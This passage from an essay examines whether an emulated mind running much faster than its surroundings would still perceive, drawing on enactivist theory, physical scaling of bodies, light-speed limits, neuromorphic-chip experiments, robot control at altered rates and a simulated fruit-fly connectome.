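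O'Regan and Noë's theory implies that an accelerated mind's experience would be different, not absent. O'Regan and Degenaar support this in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, where they stress that a perceiver can exercise mastery of the sensorimotor rules without acting at that moment. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein can also accept that experience would change rather than disappear. The world would still correct the mind's predictions, but a thousand times less often for the same amount of thinking.

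Making the theory this tolerant exposes it to an objection from Block. He imagines someone who is legally blind and so paralysed that they can control little more than their eyelids. So few rules link this person's movements to what they see that someone could program the rules into a laptop. O'Regan and Noë would then have to say that the laptop has the same visual experiences. Over any few seconds of mind time, the accelerated mind is in much the same position as the paralysed person, because almost nothing happens whatever it commands. O'Regan and Noë can reply that full awareness also requires using the rules in thought and planning, which the laptop doesn't do. But thought and planning go on in the brain, so relying more on them to explain awareness makes the loop less necessary to the theory.

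An enactivist would have to claim that experience requires some minimum speed of interaction to conclude that an accelerated mind has none. Noë's remarks about the copied brain make experience depend on interaction over time, and in an unmatched world the interaction continues, though very slowly. Suppose the world had to respond within three seconds of mind time. At *k* = 1,000 that is three milliseconds of clock time, in which a cup that has just left the table falls less than a twentieth of a millimetre and no muscle has begun to contract. The mind would then perceive almost nothing. But it is hard to see why the limit should be three seconds rather than three hours, and the slowed room makes any such limit look implausible, because you would expect to still see the things around you if they slowed to a crawl.

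Thompson and Cosmelli would deny that an emulation without a living body has experience, however fast it runs. Their stomach example suggests that an accelerated mind that somehow kept a living body would still perceive, but in short bursts. A stomach that worked a thousand times faster would digest a meal in about 15 seconds instead of four hours, then sit empty until the next one. Similarly, the mind would perceive whenever it encountered something new and spend the rest of its time thinking or remembering.

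Most of the theories therefore predict that experience would change in an unmatched world, and they differ mainly on why. Block and Clark attribute the change to the altered brain activity, and enactivists attribute it to the altered interaction. Slowing the world alters both, so it can't show which explanation is right. A test that could would have to keep the brain activity the same while changing what, if anything, responds to it.

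## What would a matched world have to supply?

A matched world keeps pace with the mind. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, notes that nothing changes if a controller and the thing it controls speed up together. An engineer could write such a world as a program and run it faster, or try to build it out of matter by making bodies small enough to move quickly, though that would achieve only part of the speedup needed.

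### How small would the body be?

Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020), in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, derive two rules for how movement speeds up as bodies shrink. The first is for movements that gravity drives. A limb of length *L* that swings freely takes

*t* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

to go back and forth, which is about 1.7 seconds for an arm of 70 centimetres. The time depends on the square root of the length, so an arm that swings *k* times faster has to be *k*² times shorter. The same goes for the height of a fall. For *k* = 1,000 the arm would be a million times shorter, or 0.7 thousandths of a millimetre, which is about the size of a small bacterium. For *k* = 1,000,000 it would be less than a hundredth of the width of an atom.

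Running animals follow this rule quite closely. *Why are the fastest runners of intermediate size?* gives top stride rates of 1.5 per second for Asian elephants, 2.3 for racehorses, about 3.5 for greyhounds and up to 6.7 for wild brown rats. If the elephant and the rat had the same shape, the elephant would be about 18 times as long as the rat. The rule predicts that the rat's stride rate should be higher by a factor of the square root of 18, or 4.2, and the actual factor is 4.5.

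The second rule is for movements that muscles drive. Suppose that a muscle turns a limb through an angle Δθ, pulling as hard as it can one way for the first half and the other way for the second. The movement takes

*t* = 2√(*I*Δθ/*T*),

where *I* is the limb's moment of inertia, meaning its resistance to being turned, and *T* is the turning force. For limbs of the same shape, *I* grows as *L*⁵. If a muscle's strength depends on its cross-section, *T* grows as *L*³, so the time is simply proportional to *L*. The tip of the limb then moves at the same speed whatever its size, and takes less time because it has less far to go. By this rule, a body for *k* = 1,000 needs to be only a thousand times shorter than ours.

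Mohamed Thangal and Donelan also ran computer models based on the measured limbs and muscles of mammals. The time to swing a limb grew as the animal's mass to the power 0.28, and the time to recover from a push grew as mass to the power 0.35. Since mass grows roughly as the cube of length, these times grow as length to the power of about 0.84 and 1.05, close to the second rule. If the same exponents held far beyond the range of real mammals, the body for *k* = 1,000 would be roughly 700 to 3,700 times shorter.

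Strengthening the muscles is a less effective way to speed up movement than shrinking the body. According to the equation, doubling the turning force cuts the time a movement takes by only 30 per cent, and a full-sized arm would need a million times the force to move a thousand times faster. A hand that normally moves at one metre per second would then travel at about three times the speed of sound.

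Hanson (2016) uses the proportional rule in *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulations. In this scenario, the size of the body an emulation can control naturally is inversely proportional to its speed. The introduction gives a height of two millimetres for an emulation running about a thousand times faster than a human.

### Life at two millimetres

Such a body would only partly match its mind. Everything that moves at a fixed speed, including sound, would seem normal, because distances and times have shrunk by the same factor. But Hanson says that gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger. In the mind's own units, gravity is *k* times weaker, so a cup that slid off a table 0.8 millimetres high would take 13 milliseconds to land, or 13 seconds of mind time, instead of the 0.4 seconds we would expect. In the same units, a breeze would push the body about as hard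 as it pushes ours, but the body would have only a thousandth of our grip on the ground.

A centrifuge could put gravity right. On a body a thousand times shorter, a pull a thousand times stronger than the Earth's makes everything fall in a thousandth of the usual time, and ordinary laboratory centrifuges can exceed that. Friction would be harder to correct. Sutton, Szczecinski and colleagues (2023), in *Phase shift between joint rotation and actuation reflects dominant forces*, compare the forces that muscles work against in limbs of different sizes. In a long limb these are mainly inertia and gravity, while in a very short one they are the springiness and stickiness of the joint. If *T* now stands for the time one swing takes, their scaling rules imply that

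viscous resistance / inertial resistance ∝ *T*/*L*².

Making both *T* and *L* a thousand times smaller raises this ratio a thousandfold. Our arms keep moving when the muscles relax, so we have to brake them before the end of a reach. The small arm would stop almost as soon as its muscles relaxed. A mind copied from a human brain would brake when it ought to push, and would have to learn to move differently. Engineers could give the arm smoother joints than an animal's, but the air around it would still behave like a thicker fluid.

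Living muscle would fail for another reason. It can shorten only so fast, and the second rule ignores that limit. *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* finds that the limit matters greatly for the smallest animals, whose top speed falls roughly in proportion to their length. An animal a tenth as long as another and a tenth as fast takes the same time over each stride. Below a certain size, then, shrinking an animal no longer quickens its steps, so the two-millimetre body would need artificial motors.

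The mind's eyes would be a bigger problem than its arms. Sandberg points out that the world is dim and noisy to a fast sensor, because less light arrives during each reading. At *k* = 1,000, an eye has a thousandth of the usual time to collect light. If it is also a thousand times smaller across, its pupil has a millionth of the area, so it collects a billionth of the usual light in each reading. Daylight would be about as useful to it as starlight is to us. A pupil that small, four thousandths of a millimetre wide, also blurs the light. The eye couldn't distinguish things less than about ten degrees apart, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length. The mind would need larger eyes, or many of them, and neither would move like its original's eyes.

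So shrinking the body can match the speed of a reach or of a swing, but no single size can match everything in human life at once. The compromises might be tolerable for *k* around 10, but at *k* = 1,000 the mind would have a fast body that was different from a human one.

### The same program, run faster

A virtual world avoids these problems because nothing in it has to move. The computer works out the state of the mind and the world one small step at a time:

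*m*ₙ₊₁ = *m*ₙ + *h* · *F*(*m*ₙ, *s*(*w*ₙ))

*w*ₙ₊₁ = *w*ₙ + *h* · *G*(*w*ₙ, *a*(*m*ₙ))

Here *n* counts the steps, and *h* is the length of a step in the virtual world's time, such as a thousandth of a second. The program doesn't contain the speed-up factor *k*, which determines only how many steps the computer completes per second of clock time, *k*/*h*. With this *h*, a human-speed mind needs a thousand steps a second, a mind at *k* = 1,000 needs a million, and one at *k* = 1,000,000 needs a billion.

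Velocities in the virtual world, as in any matched world, are *k* times greater and accelerations *k*² times greater when measured by an ordinary clock. At *k* = 1,000, a cup falling from a virtual table would hit the floor at 4,000 virtual metres per second instead of 4. It would break as an ordinary cup does, because its speed in the program's units would still be 4. The computer never has to calculate the forces that would tear a real arm apart.

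The match is only as good as *G*. Virtual muscles should keep their usual delay of 50 milliseconds in virtual time, which is 50 microseconds of clock time when *k* is 1,000. Virtual eyes should drift and jump as real ones do. Removing the muscle delay, even to help the mind, would give it an unfamiliar body.

Extra processors help only up to a point. Sandberg distinguishes calculations that many processors can share from those in which each result depends on the last. Processors can share some of the work of simulating a large virtual landscape, with one handling the kitchen while another handles the garden. But none can start on the next moment until the current one has been calculated. At *k* = 1,000,000, each step has to finish within a billionth of a second. Sandberg gives about a trillionth of a second as the switching time of fast electronic and optical devices, so each step could fit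 about a thousand switching operations in a row. Molecular devices might eventually switch a thousand times faster. Beyond about 10¹⁵ changes a second, however, each change takes more energy than chemical bonds can withstand, and ordinary matter starts to break up.

At *k* = 1,000 these limits are far off. The chip that controlled Schreiber's simulated bee has already run a very simple world at that speed, and a richer world mainly needs more hardware. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. The cost of simulating its surroundings should rise in much the same way.

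### How far away can the world be?

A virtual world also has to answer quickly. When the mind turns its head, the view has to turn too. Suppose that the picture should change within 20 milliseconds of mind time, a little less than the 35 milliseconds that were the shortest lag in Stetson's key-pressing experiment. On the clock, the computer then has 20/*k* milliseconds. No signal can travel faster than light, so if a reply has to come back within time *t*, the computer can be no further away than

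*D* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres per second. At *k* = 1,000 the limit is 20 microseconds, in which light covers 6 kilometres in all, or 3 kilometres each way. At *k* = 1,000,000 it is 20 billionths of a second, and the computer has to be within 3 metres.

People can tolerate a longer delay in each other's replies than in the movement of their own view. Hanson considers a meeting comfortable if the signal delay is shorter than a person's reaction time, and he calculates that emulations at *k* = 1,000 have to be within 15 kilometres of each other. At that distance, a signal's round trip takes a tenth of a second of mind time. The table applies both limits at three speeds. The last row gives the wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away over the surface, if the other person answers at once.

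| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time allowed for updating the view | 20 milliseconds | 20 microseconds | 20 nanoseconds |
| Greatest distance to the computer running the world | 3,000 km | 3 km | 3 m |
| Greatest distance for a comfortable meeting | 15,000 km | 15 km | 15 m |
| Wait for a reply from across the Earth, in mind time | 0.13 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 37 hours |

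These figures are the best possible, because they leave no time for calculation and assume that signals travel at the speed of light. Sandberg notes that signals in optical fibre travel at only about 70 per cent of that speed. In fibre, the reply from across the Earth would take more than three minutes of mind time at *k* = 1,000, which would make conversation awkward, and more than two days at *k* = 1,000,000, which is more like exchanging letters.

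The mind's own hardware has a similar limit. Barandiaran cites Varela's estimate that a nerve signal takes about 40 milliseconds to cross from one half of the brain to the other and return. At *k* = 1,000,000 the equivalent signal must make the round trip in 40 billionths of a second, so the two halves of the emulation can be no more than 6 metres apart. A mind this fast and everything it can see and touch would have to fit into a room.

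A designer can relax the limits a little by running the urgent parts of the world close to the mind. A nearby computer could redraw the view and move the virtual hands, while less urgent information, such as a change in the weather, came from further away. This works for things that change predictably, because the nearby computer can fill in the gaps, but less well for another person, who may say something surprising. Hanson expects the same difficulty for an emulation whose virtual body travels a long way from its brain. The scenery could look as good as ever, but it would respond slowly to what the emulation did.

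### Why not play a recording?

A recording would be much easier to make than a world, but it wouldn't respond to anything the accelerated mind did. An engineer could record everything a human-speed mind saw, heard and felt during a day, and play it to the accelerated mind *k* times faster. The input would arrive at the right speed and be as detailed as real life.

Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, examine this difference in a very simple simulated robot. The robot has a sensor and two motors, and it has to find the peak of a stimulus that weakens with distance, such as a light. Its "brain" is an equation that Haken, Kelso and Bunz published in 1985 to describe how people move two fingers in rhythm:

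*dφ/dt* = 1 + *s* · *dη/dt* − *a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*

The brain consists of two rhythms, and *φ* is how far one is ahead of the other. The stimulus at the robot's position has strength *η*, and the sensor's sensitivity to changes in *η* is *s*. *a* and *b* set how strongly the two rhythms synchronise each other. One motor's speed is proportional to cos *φ* and the other's to cos(*φ* + *c*), where *c* is a constant. So *φ* steers the robot, steering changes *η*, and the change in *η* alters *φ*. With *a* = 5, *b* = 1, *c* = 5 and *s* = 2.5, the robot takes a fairly direct path towards the peak and then circles it.

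The team then gave the free robot a twin with the same equation. The twin receives exactly the input that the free robot generates, but its own activity has no effect on anything. If *φ*\* is the state of the twin's brain, then near the resting state

*φ*\* − *φ* = *A*e^(−8.87*t*),

where *A* is the difference at the start. The difference halves about every 0.08 seconds. Left undisturbed, then, the twin soon does the same as the free robot. A recording is enough to keep a brain like this on course, as long as nothing else affects it.

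Something besides its input always affects a real brain. When Aguilera's team added a little random noise to each robot's brain, the free robot's brain and its twin's never quite matched. The variance of the gap between them was about six times that of the noise causing it, and the gap changed slowly, so averaging wouldn't easily remove it. The free robot's brain and body continually adjust to each other's errors, but the twin's input can't help correct its errors because they have no effect on that input.

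The team also plotted how fast *φ* was changing at each value of *φ*, and called this plot the brain's dynamic signature. The twin's signature was a blurred version of what the brain equation gives by itself, while the free robot's had quite a different shape. This difference is their most striking result, but it depends a good deal on the method. To sample many situations, the team reset the free robot to a new random state every 20 milliseconds. Near the resting state, a gap between the robots shrinks by only about 16 per cent in that time, so the twin had little time to close it.

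Barandiaran, who worked on the model, uses it against Prinz's claim that the world merely helps the brain to enter certain states. He argues that the coupling matters, not the stimulation, because the same input produced different brain activity. The model shows that a recording is an unreliable substitute for a world. But Block can reply as he could to Hurley's two rooms, since the brains have diverged here too. Aguilera and colleagues allow for this reading. They also say that their results don't apply directly to real brains, and that they knew of no study comparing brain recordings under the two conditions.

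There are reasons to expect a larger effect in people. The twin catches up because its brain has a single resting state, and human brains don't settle into one. In a related study, members of the same team used settings that gave the brain equation no resting state, and the free and passive robots differed much more. Aguilera and colleagues also mention experiments by Suzuki and others on "substitutional reality", in which people watch recorded scenes presented as if they were live. The picture's consistent response to the viewer's movements was a major factor in whether the substitution worked.

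A digital emulation could avoid noise. Suppose an engineer saves a copy of the mind at nine o'clock, records its input for an hour, then restores the saved copy and plays the same input back to it. If the computer is deterministic, every state recurs in the same order. The mind decides to lift the cup when it did before and sees the cup rise, though this time its command moves nothing. The only difference is that the world no longer responds to what the mind does. Block would expect the experience to be the same, while a theory that makes live interaction part of perceiving implies that the mind perceives nothing in the second hour. Asking the mind can't settle the matter, because it would give the same answers both times.

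Even if Block is right, the exact replay only repeats an hour the mind has already had. As soon as the mind does anything different, the recording no longer matches its actions. It might reach for the cup and see its hand scratch its ear. After a few minutes of mind time, it would be like someone watching a film shot from inside another person's head. To supply new experiences of acting, the world has to compute the result of each new action, as the function *G* does.

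### Company at the same speed

Much of what people respond to is other people, so a matched world without company would leave out a large part of ordinary life. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction. For an accelerated mind, a five-second sentence from an ordinary human lasts 83 minutes of mind time at *k* = 1,000 and 58 days at *k* = 1,000,000. Sandberg thinks fast systems may therefore prefer to deal with one another and limit their contact with humans.

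Smaller differences in speed matter too. Hanson expects emulations to gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the next. Someone eight times slower than you would take 40 seconds to say a five-second sentence, and pause for a second and a half when you would expect a fifth of a second. You could follow the words, but you could hardly interrupt, laugh together or notice a hesitation. Unlike a human, the slower emulation can move to faster hardware for the meeting. Hanson imagines couples who live at different speeds meeting this way.

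Programmed companions would be easier to arrange only if they were simple. A shopkeeper with twenty stock phrases takes little computing power to run but is close to a recording. A companion who can follow a conversation and be changed by it needs a mind of its own, running at the same *k*. Hanson thinks such intelligent characters would usually be too expensive to include in a virtual world just as scenery. The inhabitants of a small village might therefore need far more computing power than its houses and hills.

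The machines running the inhabitants also have to be close together. At *k* = 1,000, Hanson's 15 kilometres would cover much of a city. At *k* = 1,000,000, everyone who wanted to talk comfortably would have to run on machines within 15 metres of one another, though their virtual houses could be any distance apart. The outside world would still run at its normal speed. At *k* = 1,000, a daily newspaper would arrive every 2.7 years of mind time, and a one-day repair to a pump in the cooling system would take just as long.

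## What do machines that run faster than life show?

Engineers at Heidelberg University have built several small worlds around BrainScaleS-2, the chip that steered the virtual bee at 1,000 times biological speed, only some of which match its speed. The prototype used in most of these experiments has only 32 neurons, and nobody suggests that it has a mind. But the equations for the loop apply to any controller and whatever it controls, so the chip can show what happens to behaviour when one runs faster than the other.

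Each neuron on the chip is an electronic circuit that obeys the same equation as a simple model of a nerve cell:

*C* · *dV/dt* = −*g*(*V* − *V*₀) + *I*

Here *V* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *V*₀ is its resting value and *I* is the incoming current. *C* measures how much charge the membrane stores, and *g* measures how easily charge leaks away. After a disturbance, the voltage returns to rest over a time of about *C*/*g*. That is 10 or 20 milliseconds in a typical nerve cell, and 10 or 20 millionths of a second in the circuit.

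The speed is therefore built into the hardware. A computer can pause a program at any time, but analogue neurons are much harder to slow down or halt, as Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*. The neurons keep running even if the world responds late.

### Pong and a virtual bee

The easiest way to give such a chip a world that matches its speed is to run the world on the chip too. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence*, did this with a simplified version of the video game Pong in which a solid wall replaces the opponent. A small digital processor beside the neurons ran the game. The neurons received the ball's position along one axis, and their firing rates set the point the paddle moved towards.

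The processor also taught the network. It scored each aim from 0 to 1 and changed the strength *w* of every connection according to

Δ*w* ∝ (*R* − *R̄*) · *e*,

where *R* is the latest score, *R̄* is the average of recent scores, and *e* records how closely the two connected neurons had just fired together. An unusually good aim strengthened the connections that had been active, and an unusually bad one weakened them. The network learned to follow the ball closely. Electrical noise in the circuits helped, because it made the network try slightly different aims. A desktop computer simulating the same neurons took at least ten times as long.

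The virtual bee of Schreiber and colleagues had a harder task because it had to remember where it had been. Each run lasted 200 milliseconds, equivalent to 3.3 minutes for a real bee. The bee wandered away from its nest for the first quarter of the run, then flew back and circled the nest until the end. To improve its aim, the team bred 320 generations of 15 bees, keeping the connection strengths that worked best. The average error in finding the nest fell from 4.9 to 1.0 per cent of the outward distance.

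Those 4,800 journeys would have taken more than 11 days at a real bee's speed, but the chip finished them in 32 minutes. The flights took only 16 of those minutes, and the rest presumably went on loading settings and reading out results. Flying each generation's 15 bees side by side at normal speed would still have taken 17.8 hours, because no generation could start before the previous one had finished.

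Schreiber and colleagues sped up the body and the surroundings as well as the brain because, they say, the parts would otherwise act on different timescales and the chip could not reproduce the biology plausibly or accurately. This is a requirement for a faithful copy of a bee, but it does not establish whether a copy with mismatched timescales could still find its way home.

The bee's memory suggests how speeding up only the brain might go wrong. The bee finds its nest by adding up its movements, which amounts to multiplying speed by time. Suppose its brain ran at *k* = 1,000 while its sensors still reported an ordinary flying speed of 7 metres per second. After ten seconds of clock time the bee would have flown 70 metres, but a memory that added up mind time would record 70 kilometres. The mistake needn't matter by itself, because the sum would run down at the same inflated rate on the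 way home. But each memory connection has only about a thousand possible strengths, so the memory would probably be full soon after take-off.

### A robot with hard-disk arms

A physical body is much harder to speed up. Schreiber's doctoral thesis, *Accelerated neuromorphic cybernetics* (2020), describes a robot built to keep pace with the chip. Its name, PlayPen, comes from a science-fiction story by Greg Egan in which the inhabitants of a fast simulation need a laboratory in the slow physical world.

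The difficulty is power. Suppose that a motor moves a mass *m* from rest through a distance *x* in a time *t*, with constant acceleration. The final speed is 2*x*/*t*, so the kinetic energy is 2*mx*²/*t*² and the average power is

*P* = 2*mx*²/*t*³.

Making the same movement *k* times faster therefore takes *k*³ times the power, or a billion times as much for *k* = 1,000. The table applies the formula to a 3-gram light sensor that moves one millimetre.

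| Clock time for the movement | Mind time at *k* = 1,000 | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8.3 minutes | 48 billionths of a watt |
| 0.5 milliseconds | 0.5 s | 48 watts |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 s | 6 kilowatts |
| 0.01 milliseconds | 0.01 s | 6 megawatts |

Nerves control movements that last roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, so a robot running a thousand times faster would have to move within 0.01 to 0.1 milliseconds. Schreiber settled for about half a millisecond and looked for cheap parts that were fast enough. Hard disks contain suitable ones, because the arm that reads the disk has to jump to a new track within a few milliseconds. PlayPen joins two of these arms to slide a light sensor over a screen.

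In the first version, long carbon-fibre tubes connected the arms to the sensor, and their inertia slowed the machine down. The second version dropped the arm extensions and used a lighter, stiffer sensor head, which weighed 4.6 grams with its rods. It could shake the sensor back and forth about 300 times a second over a third of a millimetre. At *k* = 1,000, that is one shake every 3.3 seconds of mind time.

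When the robot homed in on a target, it still swung back and forth only about once every 10 milliseconds, or 10 seconds of mind time. Schreiber estimates that this is 10 to 100 times too slow for a limb, and suggests thinking of the sensor as a whole animal moving through a scene. Power rises with the cube of speed, so moving ten times faster would take a thousand times more power. A better design might keep the sensor still and steer its view with lightweight mirrors.

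PlayPen's robot body was therefore fast, but not fast enough to match the chip fully. The chip could still control it. In one experiment, three light detectors fed four motor neurons through 12 adjustable connections, and the robot had to find the brightest spot on a lit surface. An evolutionary algorithm bred 100 generations of 50 networks and tested each network four times. The 20,000 trials took two and a half hours and would have taken about three months at biological speed. Even when evolution started from random connections, the networks worked after about 20 generations, and the robot ended up in the middle of the bright area. When evolution started from connections that Schreiber had set by hand, the robot tended to settle a little to one side.

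In the model of the hand, a fast mind regained control by reacting more gently to its errors. Here the evolutionary algorithm found suitable strengths by trial and error, without information about the mismatch. But a slow body can easily find a bright spot, because the spot doesn't move.

In 2024, engineers in Heidelberg attached the full-sized chip to a small electric motor that they had not sped up. At its rated speed, the motor turns once in about 0.3 seconds, which is nearly five minutes of mind time. A magnetic sensor sent the motor's angle to the chip through 256 input channels, and six neurons switched the current in the motor's three coils. The engineers trained the network to copy a conventional controller, and it turned the motor smoothly.

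The mismatch did no harm because the network needed no memory. The right current depends only on the motor's present angle, so the neurons could settle on a response long before the angle changed. Tikhonov's theorem predicts this kind of reflex for a very fast mind in a slow world. A controller that had to compare one turn of the motor with the previous one would have needed to retain information from five minutes earlier.

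### Counting steps instead of seconds

Engineers also train controllers for ordinary robots in simulations that run faster than real time. *Neurosim* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) describes a drone simulator that produces about 2,700 frames a second on one desktop graphics card. The speed-up factor *k* is that rate divided by the number of frames each simulated second needs. A camera that needs 1,000 frames would give *k* = 2.7, and an ordinary camera taking 30 pictures a second would give *k* = 90.

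Neurosim has two ways of handling a slow controller. In one mode, the simulator and the controller advance in lockstep, so the virtual drone stays still while the controller computes its next command. The program therefore sets the relative timing of mind and world, whatever hardware runs it. In the other mode, the simulator sends data without waiting for the controller, as a real drone would. A real drone keeps falling while its controller computes, so a controller that flew well in lockstep might crash outdoors.

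Many robots reduce this problem by dividing the work between a large, slow model and a simpler, faster controller. The model issues a batch of commands, often called an action chunk, and the controller turns each command into forces at the joints. The robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next, but the last commands in a chunk are based on old observations.

A network trained at a single step length can misjudge speeds when the step length changes. If something changes at a rate *v*, it changes by *v*Δ*t* in each step of length Δ*t*, and a network trained with a fixed Δ*t* can learn this product without learning *v* and Δ*t* separately. For example, an object moving at one metre per second advances 2.5 millimetres per step at 400 steps a second, but 5 millimetres per step at 200. When such a network is trained at 400 steps a second and run at 200, it responds as if the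 object were moving twice as fast. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) reports that networks trained to predict the world at one fixed step length often do much worse at others. Its remedy is to vary the step length during training and give it to the network as an extra input.

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the command rate affects models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The models had learned to send 20 commands a second. Eight models completed an average of 93 per cent of their tasks at that rate, but 15 per cent at five commands a second, with the same number of seconds for each task. The team had predicted in writing that changing the rate would do little harm.

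The failure occurs because the arm moves slowly. Each command specifies how far the hand should move, up to 5 centimetres. At 20 commands a second, the arm has only 50 milliseconds for each and completes about 17 per cent of the distance, so a 5-centimetre command moves the hand about 8 millimetres. The models therefore learn to command much larger movements than the task requires. At five commands a second, the arm has 200 milliseconds and completes about 64 per cent, so the same command moves the hand more than 3 centimetres. The hand overshoots, and the error builds up over a chunk of commands before the model receives a new picture.

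At the lower rate, one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, kept only 10 per cent of its normal success. Giving it four times as long, so that it could send as many commands as before, raised this to 21 per cent. The team then kept the time between pictures the same as in training, and the figure rose to 80 per cent. The main problem was therefore that the arm moved for too long on outdated information. People operating a remote hand through a delay had the same problem.

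Sending commands at a quarter of the usual rate corresponds to *k* = ¼, a mind slower than its world. An accelerated controller would have the opposite problem, because the arm would have hardly begun to carry out one command when the next arrived. Cui and colleagues also tested faster rates, up to 100 commands a second. Averaged over all five altered rates, success ranged from 85 per cent for the best model to 42 per cent for Cosmos Policy, which predicts video as well as actions. The team suggests that learning from video at a fixed frame rate ties a model's actions to that rate, but only two of the tested models predict video.

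The problem has a fairly simple solution when the controller can learn movement in units of seconds. *ODE Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns a direction and speed of movement for each situation, rather than a list of steps, so engineers can choose the step length when they run it. One trained model succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time at 20 commands a second, 93.3 per cent at 40 and 92.5 per cent at 80. It took the same time to finish the task at each of the faster rates, because the extra commands only filled in points along the same path.

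A brain has in effect trained at a single step length all its life. An emulation of it would inherit habits that depend on how far a hand moves during a given amount of thought, and at *k* = 1,000 these would all be wrong at once. The robot results suggest that such habits can be relearned in terms of clock time, and that practice at many different speeds, which no human gets, would have made the change easier.

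### Moving faster than the teacher

Robots that learn by imitation usually copy the pace of their human teachers along with the task. People tend to be slow when steering a robot arm by remote control, so engineers have tried to make robots move faster than the demonstrations they learned from. This creates another kind of mismatch, because the robot speeds up but gravity and the physical properties of the objects it handles stay the same.

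In *SAIL*, Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) sped up robots that had learned tasks from demonstrations. The robots reached up to four times the demonstrated speed in simulation and up to 3.2 times in the real world. *SAIL* names two main obstacles: the robot's mechanics behave differently at speed, and the robot ends up in situations that never occurred in the demonstrations. Following the same path at 3.2 times the speed requires about ten times the acceleration, so an arm that carried a cup gently in the demonstration might now spill it.

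*VOLT* (2026) found that speeding up every action made failures worse, especially where the robot had to be precise. It instead marks the parts of each demonstration that can safely go faster and deletes some of the recorded steps there. A robot trained on the shortened recordings moves faster when reaching across a table but keeps its usual speed when fitting a part into a hole.

It is hard to decide which parts of a task can go faster, and several teams have used people as a guide. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) takes the pace from videos of humans doing similar work by hand. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) trains a model to predict how fast a quicker demonstrator would follow a given path, then retimes the robot's training demonstrations to match. On a task of stacking three cups into a pyramid, SAIL took 14.7 seconds and succeeded 40 per cent of the time. The robot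 trained on the retimed demonstrations was 4.2 times faster, taking about 3.5 seconds, and succeeded more than twice as often.

Learning from faster demonstrations sped a robot up surprisingly little. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, a robot trained only on the quickest recordings in the DROID collection ran 7 per cent faster than one trained on all of them, although the quickest recordings were 50 per cent faster than average.

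A robot can also choose its pace while it acts. The controller in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) proposes actions at several speeds and checks them against the arm's limits and the task's demands before picking one. A person carrying a full cup does something similar.

An accelerated mind with a strong artificial body could use all these methods. But the gains so far are only three- or fourfold, far short of *k* = 1,000, and they come from removing the teachers' slowness. Moving the hand faster also does not change how fast a released cup falls.

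### A fly's wiring in a simulated body

The bee's network had 18 neurons on the chip, and the Pong network was about as simple. Emulations of whole insect nervous systems are much larger, but they aren't designed to match the chip's speed. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 simulated neurons from a map of one fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. They put it in a simulated body called NeuroMechFly. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), this body was originally based on X-ray scans of a real fly and has 65 segments.

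The team took the network's wiring from the map and its settings from an earlier model, and did not train it. Two fixed rules connect the network to the body. One turns smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and the other turns activity in the leg neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of smell behind walls. On average, they reached 95 per cent of the sources. When the team shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached 18 per cent.

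The joining rules calculate which side the smell is stronger on, and the network sets how strongly to turn towards or away from it. So the result shows that the fly's wiring supplies an appropriate attraction to smells, but not that it computes the turn.

The most relevant experiment recorded the commands sent to the legs during each successful search and played them back to the body. The body started in the same place but faced 30 degrees away from its original direction, and its senses could not change the commands. It reached 2 per cent of the sources, whereas a fly with its senses connected reached 94 per cent from the same starting position. The playback failed because small differences in direction grow as a fly walks, and only feedback can correct them. Aguilera's simulated robot had a similar weakness when it received a recording of another robot's input.

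As in any virtual world, the speed of the computer does not affect what the simulated fly does. A signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and the network receives a new picture of the arena for each 50-millisecond step of the body, but both intervals are in simulated time. The ratio between simulated time and clock time would matter only if the fly had to interact with something outside the program.

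The simulated fly can also learn. Training weakened certain connections whenever a smell coincided with a signal that stands for punishment. Before training, every fly walked to the source of the smell, and afterwards none of the 20 did. We know which numbers changed and how they altered the fly's turn, but that doesn't tell us whether anything was unpleasant to it. An enactivist who required a living body for experience would say nothing was, and Block would want to know whether the simulated activity was of the right kind.

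When a program is trained to move a body, lifelike movement reveals little about what the original brain contributed, and less about whether the body feels anything. Minnick and colleagues mention an experiment that connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body through a program trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. Training can therefore make up for almost any brain. The controller in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) also relies on training, with a fly's wiring built into a network that then learns to move the body.

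The playback test has the same limitation. It shows that finding a smell depends on a live feedback loop, but so does keeping a house warm. If a boiler repeated yesterday's switching with the thermostat disconnected, the house would soon be too hot or too cold, but that would not show that the thermostat had felt warmth.

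## Would coupling to a simulated world count?

Suppose engineers emulate a human brain, give it a virtual body in a virtual kitchen, and run all of this at *k* = 1,000. The emulation reaches for a cup and knocks it off the table, and the cup falls at the usual rate in mind time. If the engineers have modelled everything accurately, the emulation goes through the same states as a human-speed mind in a real kitchen. But the cup and the hand are both parts of a program. Some theorists would accept this as a live loop with a world. Others would deny that the emulation experiences anything, even at *k* = 1, because it isn't alive.

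### A robot that feels

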